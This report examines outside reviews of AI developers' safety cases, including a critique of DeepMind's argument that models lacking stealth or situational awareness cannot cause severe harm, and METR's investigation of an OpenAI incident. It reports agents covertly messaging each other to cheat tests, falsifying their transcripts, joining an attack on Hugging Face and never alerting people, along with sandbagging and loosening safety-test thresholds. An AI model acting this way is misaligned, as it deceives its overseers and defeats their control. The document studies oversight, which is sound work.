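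Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes some of the five stealth tests and eleven awareness tests. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve requests faster by breaking the rules, but it loses points if an occasional check catches it. In one awareness test, the model has to write a long answer, but a setting in its configuration keeps its answers short. It passes only if it notices the setting and changes it.

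### Four person-months of work

The six reviewers came from the AI safety organisations Arcadia Impact and SaferAI and from City St George's, University of London. Some had never worked on a safety case before. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Phuong clarified the main claim before they started, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

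The review used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield developed with Rushby. It requires each argument in a safety case to explain why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Since Bloomfield was using his own method, the paper is not a neutral test of it.

Following Leveson's recommendation, the team tried to show that the model was unsafe to deploy. Each member first read the paper alone, to avoid groupthink. Their first notes already included many of the problems that the team later worked out in detail, and members with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more of them. A few experienced readers might therefore find many of the faults in such a paper within days.

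The safety case's main claim is that a given model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Phuong and colleagues did not define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties. The paper also says the case covers "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android and Chrome.

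The reviewers then drew up their own model of the system DeepMind might be deploying, with eleven components, including the language model, its memory, its tools, the software that monitors it and the people who can intervene. DeepMind's tests mainly examined the language model. But a language model that is bad at working out its situation may not need that ability if another component puts the information in its instructions.

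In one route to harm the team described, a Gemini model that helps maintain DeepMind's safety tests slightly loosens a scoring threshold, and months later a more capable model passes the weakened test. In another, an engineer gives a coding agent too much access. The agent changes some settings, a colleague approves the change, and Google Cloud fails under ordinary load. The second route requires no stealth, awareness or hidden aims, so it counts against the safety case only if the case is meant to cover accidents as well as scheming.

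**Logic.** Two members each checked one half of the argument and then criticised each other's work. Their published list has 20 defeaters, and DeepMind's paper had already raised ten of them. For example, Phuong and colleagues had noted that AI agents might act too quickly for human overseers, and that a company might save money by overseeing them less closely than it oversees its employees. This was unusually candid, but Assurance 2.0 requires an author to resolve such doubts or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The reviewers found that DeepMind had done neither.

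One of the new defeaters concerns the claim that lacking either ability is enough. Suppose DeepMind is 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks awareness, and that these judgements are independent. If severe harm requires both abilities, DeepMind can be very confident:

*1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99*

The reviewers think either ability could be enough in some circumstances. A stealthy model might be told everything it needs to know, for instance, and an aware one might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The model would then have to lack both:

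*0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81*

The same test results therefore support 99% confidence or 81%, depending on whether the first half of the argument is right.

### Can accidents refute a claim about sabotage?

The first half relies on a comparison with employees. Phuong and colleagues argued that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to succeed. Their diagram states this more strongly: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". It cites threat modelling and examples as evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison.

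They then looked for counterexamples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. In both cases, people with access to a powerful system caused the damage without needing to hide anything, because the usual controls failed. An appendix briefly adds Société Générale, the French bank where a trader concealed huge unauthorised bets.

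| Incident | Estimated loss | Above the reviewers' $1 billion threshold? | Did anyone deceive the overseers on purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Up to £2.3 billion in the UK alone | Very probably | No |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | More than $460 million | No | No |
| Société Générale, 2008 | About €4.9 billion | Yes | Yes |

Knight Capital's loss is less than half the amount the reviewers call severe. For CrowdStrike, they give a British loss of "$2 billion or more", but the title of the article they cite gives "up to £2.3bn", which is an upper estimate. The outage was worldwide, so its total loss very probably still passes the threshold.

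The CrowdStrike outage refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it, because people under ordinary oversight did cause severe harm. An accident is a fair counterexample here, even though the argument is about scheming, because the reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately made its main claim broad, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

DeepMind could fall back on a narrower premise, that ordinary oversight stops nearly everyone who tries to cause severe harm deliberately. Accidents are weaker evidence against this. They show that some dangerous changes get through when nobody disguises them, so a saboteur may only need to make a change that looks like an honest mistake. But we hear about the mistakes that got through and rarely about those that somebody caught. Suppose a company's checks catch 999 of every 1,000 dangerous changes.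 If its staff make thousands of dangerous mistakes, it will probably have a disaster sooner or later, yet a saboteur who tries once has only a 0.1% chance of success. A saboteur who could try 1,000 times without arousing suspicion would have a much better chance:

*1 − 0.999 to the thousandth power ≈ 0.63*

An employee would lose their job long before the thousandth attempt, but an AI model that writes much of a company's code might keep going, because its overseers expect mistakes and correct them. How much we can learn about AI sabotage from the accidents therefore depends on how many chances the model gets and on what its overseers do when they catch it. DeepMind had listed among its own doubts that a model would get more chances than an employee.

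Société Générale is the best of the three counterexamples because the trader deliberately deceived the bank's controls. It's odd that the reviewers mention it only in passing. DeepMind could reply that he was exceptionally good at concealment, and that dispute would be hard to settle because the paper never precisely defines "top human-level stealth". The reviewers showed that the premise needs much better evidence, but not that a model with mediocre stealth could deliberately cause a disaster.

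### Why failing the tests was weak evidence

Even if severe harm requires both abilities, DeepMind had to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one. Two of the reviewers weighed the test results by how much more likely those results would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model without stealth would fail DeepMind's stealth tests 95% of the time, and a model with stealth would fail them 10% of the time. Starting from even odds, a failure raises the chance that the model lacks stealth to about 90%. But a model might do badly on the tests and still be stealthy in deployment, where it has better tools and memory. If a stealthy model would therefore fail the tests 60% of the time rather than 10%, a failure raises the chance only to about 61%.

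The reviewers published no figures of their own because they thought any would be too subjective. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was bad at these particular tasks, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in deployment.

The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests provided much evidence. In one, the model had to do something forbidden and conceal it. In the other, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system would miss it. Failing the customer support test could just mean that the model was bad at planning. The other two tests counted slightly against DeepMind's claim. In one, models swayed people's decisions without being detected between 35% and 56% of the time.

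Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the model to realise that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Most also took place in a single session, whereas a deployed agent with a memory could learn about its surroundings over many sessions.

A model might also fail a test on purpose, which is called sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did nothing to rule it out. The problem is somewhat circular, because a model that could sandbag convincingly would already have some of the stealth and awareness that the tests are supposed to detect.

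### The three counter-cases

Finally, the reviewers built three counter-cases to argue that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, a more modest aim than showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

The first counter-case is that DeepMind's test results cannot establish that the model lacks the abilities. It adds a more general objection to those above. Engineers of systems that could cause severe harm often have to show that the chance of failure is around one in a billion, and no known method can show this by testing a system from the outside. Even under ideal conditions, it would take about three billion trials without a failure to be 95% confident of such a rate.

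The second is about human oversight. DeepMind did not say who would check the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut it down. AI systems can produce more work than people can read, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. Human overseers get tired, and they may come to trust a system that is usually right. AI models may also write some of the software that later monitors AI models.

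The third counter-case is that tests of a finished model are never enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. The developer might update the model after the tests, the test software might be faulty, managers might weaken oversight to save money, or the people running the tests might not be competent. Haddon-Cave made the opposite complaint about safety case audits, so a good review presumably needs to cover both the product and the organisation.

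The second counter-case is probably the most useful to DeepMind, because it identifies missing information that DeepMind could supply. Much of the first and third would apply to almost any AI safety case that relies on tests, and the reviewers say the gaps they found reflect the state of the field. A decision-maker could not use these broader objections to tell a strong safety case from a weak one, even if they are correct.

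### What the reviewers could not find out

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in any decision to deploy the model. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a document about the model's abilities and safety, cites the safety case, but DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Google released the model on 25 March 2025, according to PauseAI's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), an open letter to DeepMind's chief executive, and Phuong's paper did not come out until May. DeepMind may have done the analysis before the release, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

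The reviewers also could not tell whether documents such as a hazard log were unpublished or did not exist. They spent part of their four person-months building substitutes, including the eleven-component model and their own list of routes to harm. If they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they say, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before continuing.

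A reader of a published paper can find gaps in its argument but will seldom discover that a stated fact is wrong. METR needed unpublished material to find the miscount in Anthropic's staff survey. But DeepMind had published its tests, so lack of access does not explain why none of the steps listed by the reviewers of its safety case involved running them. Without running them, the reviewers could say that sandbagging or poor test design might have affected the results, but they had no new data on whether either had.

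For future reviews, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to let trusted reviewers run tests, read logs and watch the monitoring systems at work. A developer that has to keep evidence secret should at least say that the evidence exists and what role it plays in the argument. They also suggest that a developer name the weakest parts of its own case. Reviewers should ideally form their own view of the weak points before seeing that list, so that it does not limit where they look.

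One advantage of working from public material was that the reviewers had no confidential evidence that DeepMind could ask them to remove. Unlike METR, they also did not depend on a veto going unused.

### A research paper judged as a deployment document

The reviewers held the paper to the standard for a safety case that supports a deployment decision, which may be too strict. If Phuong and colleagues were mainly proposing a set of tests and showing how they might fit into an argument, it is not surprising that their paper has no hazard log or plan for shutting the model down. The reviewers acknowledge that the paper may have been exploratory research, and they praise it as unusually explicit about its reasoning.

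DeepMind's later use of the argument weakens this defence. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that outside testers had found Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in some limited circumstances. It concluded that this was "very unlikely" to cause severe harm because the model lacked stealth and situational awareness. It cited Phuong's paper for the argument and used the same tests, in which Gemini 3 Pro passed three of eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. DeepMind also had other evidence, including outside testers' view that the model was unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging AI research. It still called the approach exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The argument therefore helped reassure people about a released model, although it did not have to meet the standard for a deployment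 decision.

The reviewers also noted, without elaborating, that the safety case addresses the model's ability to scheme, not its tendency to do so. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios. The more often models misbehave in such tests, the more a developer has to rely on the models being too limited to do serious damage.

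DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly to the review. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) came out on 17 April, ten days before the date on the review. It introduces a "tracked" level of stealth and situational awareness, at which DeepMind could not rule out that a model might significantly undermine human control without extra safeguards. DeepMind will periodically assess the misalignment risk from any model that reaches this level, including from high-risk uses inside the company. This partly provides what the reviewers wanted, but there is no evidence that their draft influenced the change.

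The new framework requires a safety case only when a model reaches one of the higher "critical" levels. A model could therefore reach the tracked level for stealth without anyone writing a safety case for outsiders to challenge. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also says that the tracked level is vague and that it is unclear which tests would determine whether a model had reached it.

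### Does criticism discourage publication?

The reviewers worry that public criticism could discourage developers from sharing their safety cases. DeepMind published an unusually clear argument and received 20 defeaters and three counter-cases, criticism that a developer could avoid by publishing nothing. The reviewers tried to reduce this risk by keeping their criticism constructive and tied to evidence. They also recommend that a safety case name the company as its author instead of individual employees, because the company makes the decision and people find criticism uncomfortable.

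Publishing little also attracts criticism. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes a letter in which lawmakers criticized the company for publishing too little safety information about Gemini 2.5 Pro and publishing it late. DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments. A company can answer a general complaint about secrecy with a short statement, but it can't answer 20 specific doubts about an argument that way, so a company that only wants to avoid embarrassment may still prefer to say little.

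DeepMind has continued to publish since the review. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a long section on loss of control, with an assessment against the tracked level and a list of key assumptions. This is mildly encouraging, but the evidence comes from only one company over about six months, and DeepMind may have had other reasons to publish.

### The outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1

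Another outside review in 2026 also relied on public evidence, but it examined a single finding. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers thought this was probably right, but that the evidence would be too weak for more powerful models.

Anthropic's conclusion depended heavily on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also questioned an automated test in which the model had to analyse and design RNA sequences. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the small units of text that it processes, while people had two to three hours for the same task. The reviewers priced a million tokens at about $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, so the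 human attempt would have cost $300 to $750. The model also had a graphics processor, which narrows the cost gap somewhat, but it might still have scored higher with a larger budget.

The Mythos review found these weaknesses by counting experts and comparing budgets, much as the DeepMind reviewers found that eleven tests were closer to three. Neither team could check what the developer had left out. The Mythos reviewers were particularly concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders an early version of the model to test for other risks, such as autonomous behaviour. Publishing more would only partly solve this, because details of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon. An outside reviewer would have to see those details in confidence.

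## Outside assessors inside OpenAI and other developers in 2026

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether the documents they wanted were unpublished or had never existed. This is easier to find out from inside a company, and during 2026 several AI developers let outsiders see their internal systems or work in their offices. METR did much of this work, though its first report did not review a safety case.

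### A risk report written by outsiders

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. They also supplied unpublished information, such as how they used the models internally. METR examined whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that built them, considering means (what harm the agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether anyone would stop them). The main conclusion, as given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge.

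METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments like this separately from reviews of what developers have written. A reviewer works from claims the developer has already chosen. The coding agent's safety case, for example, covers only customers who keep the monitor running. A reviewer could check every step of it without asking about the developer's own engineers, who might use the agent with the monitor off. An assessor who starts from the possible harm would probably ask about them early, because those engineers may be writing the code that trains the next model.

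An assessor who writes an independent account also has conclusions to defend, and nobody has the job of attacking those conclusions. The assessor still depends on the companies for evidence. According to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's copy of METR's own summary, METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what unpublished evidence METR could make public. METR told readers that, apart from gaps marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

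### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, mostly about how to cheat on the test, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

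OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

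OpenAI and the assessors agreed that the investigation would cover seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what was left out: whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were any good. OpenAI also set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. It had said elsewhere that agents had used similar message boards since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

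These limits excluded much of what a reviewer of a safety case would most want to know. For example, METR reports the events that led up to the attack on Hugging Face, but it had agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate. Agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, which led OpenAI to start a security investigation and pause some tests. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and the attack followed within days.

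METR had more success in checking whether its evidence was complete. At first OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts that it had selected, each a record of what an individual agent did and wrote. METR drew a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written the 15 about the attack. It found only three of those agents. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, estimated that METR had about 30% of the relevant activity, and then supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. In the new set, METR matched 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and thought it had found the agents behind six more.

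Other reviewers could use this check whenever a developer gives them a selection of records. It mattered here because METR learned only from the fuller set that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

### What the investigation showed about oversight

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back, but no agent alerted a person. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. A safety case that relies on agents to report one another would need strong evidence to outweigh this finding.

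In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of its actions. The falsifications were small, obvious experiments, mostly meant to fool an automatic scorer, and METR found few signs that the agents were trying to deceive people. But monitors and reviewers rely on such records, so a developer that cites them as evidence should also show that its agents cannot alter them.

METR's method also had a weakness. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also made up about 5% of the attackers. METR said it could not rule out that the model had lied about what it read. A model from another company could have rechecked a sample, though OpenAI might not have given it access to confidential transcripts.

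OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. It limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though METR's private report had contained more than a hundred. METR also changed the emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented. In a footnote, METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting and negotiating redactions, but that it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for this admission, which is fairly direct evidence that a reviewer who takes no fee can still have a reason to be lenient.

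According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks attacking one of the safeguards, OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found a number of new weaknesses. METR published the results on 22 October.

### The September pledges

After details of the Hugging Face attack came out, Anthropic said it would bring in embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems.

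Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the case for placing outside assessors inside developers. Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release, which is too late to catch problems that arise in training or internal use. Some risks also depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every place where it uses its agents. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to do this work itself, but the July attack is a good example of what testing a finished product would have missed.

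A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such assessments "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It recommended that assessors try to verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims, which would be close to reviewing a safety case from the inside.

OpenAI also published principles for outside assessors in September. They give the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay makes sense for a security hole, which criminals could exploit as soon as they read about it. It is harder to justify for a finding that the company's evidence is weak, since the people deciding whether to release a model may need to know immediately.

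OpenAI had also made commitments under the White House Accord, and it later presented its embedded assessments as fulfilling them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

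OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on. It later said it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press (October 2026) quotes it as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not disclosed what the violations were, though employers often keep such details private.

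The three replied in a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns to a news site about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and denied doing anything improper in their dealings with METR. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. In the letter, the three also said they were concerned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what outside auditors could see.

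Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI kept working with METR, as the monitoring tests published later that month and a new agreement in November show. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to assessors, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe and may avoid them all.

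*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that the dismissals expose the danger of that policy. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and clearly sympathizes with them, but his argument does not depend on the three being innocent. A company that polices itself decides whether its own critics have broken the rules, and it holds most of the evidence.

### The November agreements

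In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that investigates how AI models behave.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
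|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and some researchers | Two reports, after redactions |
| Goodfire | Problems in training, found by studying the inside of the model | The model's internal workings | Lessons as the work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
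| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that existing tests may have missed | Versions of the model from that run, with training and monitoring records | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | A report on released models only, after redactions |

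OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Apollo's assignment is the closest to an adversarial review. A year earlier, OpenAI had described outside assessments as a way to confirm its safety claims or add evidence for them. Apollo, by contrast, will examine four claims that could turn out to be false:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls.
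- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would reveal an attempt.

The July attack may already count against the claim about internal use, depending on whether a test of hacking ability counts as use. Six people from Apollo will work on the assessment for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The reports will also list questions Apollo could not assess.

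Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce may ask for more access during the project. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce can make its requests and any refusals public. OpenAI also had to approve the Transluce employees involved and could screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

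Money seems to be the smaller problem. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI provides computing, devices and desks. METR also has a policy of refusing payment for such assessments, but accepts free access and computing tokens from developers. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, so it should not need OpenAI's fees. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. That matters less than it would for the other three, because Goodfire's main job is to help OpenAI find problems rather than report them to the public.

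OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information. In Apollo's case, this can include the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how redactions affected its conclusions, and Transluce may do so if the effect was significant. Transluce will also give its complete findings, including those the public cannot see, to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

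Transluce is also not allowed to publish any results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, which could matter more than redactions. At least one of the models it will study is internal, as was the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce discovered similar behaviour in December, the committee would learn about it but the public would not, whereas METR was able to describe the July attack in a public report.

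### How the access compares with the pledge

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models most important for the claims they were checking. Korbak thought Altman's promise had been an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. Mowshowitz is glad that capable outsiders will do the work, particularly as nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but he does not think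 the arrangement meets Altman's commitment.

Altman promised assessors employee-like access, but OpenAI seems to have delivered four fairly serious inspections with limits that it set or negotiated. An assessor can answer a narrow question with less access than employees have. METR, for example, can look for misbehaviour in a training run without reading messages about marketing. But a narrow question leaves out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

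The access Anthropic gave METR's team in October comes closer to the company's own pledge, though it went to one organisation instead of four. OpenAI's use of several organisations could make it easier for them to check each other's work, but they mostly study different subjects. The main exception may be monitoring, which both Apollo and METR have worked on.

### Employees as a source for reviewers

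Employees can point a reviewer to problems that no document mentions. "They tell you what you're missing," Von Arx told NPR. Employees will do this only if they feel free to talk, and OpenAI's terms make that harder in two ways.

If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI would then probably know who had come forward. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but they wouldn't know to ask for someone unless they already knew that the person had something to say.

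Suppose that the monitor for the coding agent was switched off for a week, that no log shows it, and that five employees know. If each has a 30% chance of telling an assessor in private, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

*1 − 0.7 to the fifth power ≈ 0.83*

If the need to involve the company cuts each person's chance to 5%, the result is

*1 − 0.95 to the fifth power ≈ 0.23*

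These figures are invented, but they show how a rule that allows conversations can prevent most of the useful ones. Better access to the logs would not help here, because the logs do not contain the fault.

The other obstacle is that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule makes sense, because an employee may misremember or misunderstand, and a formal attestation commits the company in a way that a casual remark does not. But the rule also lets OpenAI decline to confirm something embarrassing, and an assessor without access to internal messages may struggle to find other proof. Apollo can at least tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limited its conclusions.

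Working alongside a company's staff can also make assessors less willing to criticise them. METR's August footnote shows how this can happen even during a short visit. Suppose an assessor working from outside finds 40% of serious faults and reports 90% of those, exposing 36% of the total. If the same assessor working inside finds 80% but reports only 60% of those, they expose 48%. In this example, embedding exposes more faults as long as the embedded assessor reports more than 45% of those they find.

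A developer can try to help assessors detect more problems without making them less likely to report what they find. OpenAI's protocols include cool-off periods and conflict-of-interest disclosures. If a cool-off period delays assessors from taking jobs at OpenAI, they have less reason to please the company. A second team that has never worked inside the company could also read the first team's notes and check whether its published report left out anything serious. Employees who talk to assessors would still need a clear rule about what they can say and some assurance that they won't lose their jobs for following it.

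## Rules and proposals for AI reviewers: independence, access and liability

OpenAI could largely set the terms for its four assessors because few laws deal with outside review of AI models. The European Union has the most detailed rules, but they call for outside testing of the model, not outside review of the developer's argument that it is safe. California and New York only ask developers to describe their use of outsiders. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, though only of compliance.

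### The European code

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice from July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary. The drafters assumed these duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

Before a signatory releases a new model, independent external evaluators must test it for the serious risks the code covers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The developer can skip this if the model is about as safe as an earlier one, judging by benchmark scores and any known differences. The earlier model can predate the code, so it may never have had an outside test. The developer can also go ahead without evaluators if it started looking early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public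 call that stayed open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The think tank interface had proposed a similar default, with an exemption after an unsuccessful four-week search. It also wanted the EU's AI Office, which oversees these rules, to accredit assessors. The code instead lists the qualifications an evaluator needs, and the developer applies the list, appoints the evaluator and explains its choice to the AI Office.

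The code's appendix on outside evaluation doesn't specify who pays for it. Its definition of "independent external" excludes anyone who depends on the developer financially. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would presumably fail, but one that hoped for a second contract might pass.

On paper, the code gives evaluators fairly generous access. Where appropriate, they should see the model's written reasoning and internal workings, relevant training data, past test results, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests.

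The nearest thing to a safety case is the model report that each developer sends to the AI Office. It must contain a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that justification would fail. The AI Office normally receives it by the day of release, with only the redactions that national security law requires. But the code does not require the outside evaluators to assess the justification, so the AI Office would be the only body outside the company with that job.

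The AI Office can at least draw on the Commission's powers. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could demand information, obtain access to models or order a recall.

### Disclosure in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on developers that build very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework that includes their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently satisfy both requirements by writing that it used no outside evaluators. If it uses them, it decides whom to hire, what to pay them, and whether they test the model or judge the safety argument.

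A developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework, so it can be fined for skipping an outside review that the framework promises. But it can drop the promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that a 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits starting in 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law because enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

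New York's original RAISE Act required a yearly third-party compliance audit, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but the legislature dropped the requirement. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has nearly the same disclosure requirements as SB 53. A new state office can add reporting and publication requirements, so it could perhaps demand more detail about outside reviews without a new law.

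### Illinois and the licensing of reviewers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require audits. Large developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The developer therefore chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the audit. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 and covers the act's section on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to the vendor Carahsoft's summary, *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

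This is a compliance review, so a developer with a weak framework could pass it.

| Rule | Is outside review compulsory? | What the outsider must do | Who chooses the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
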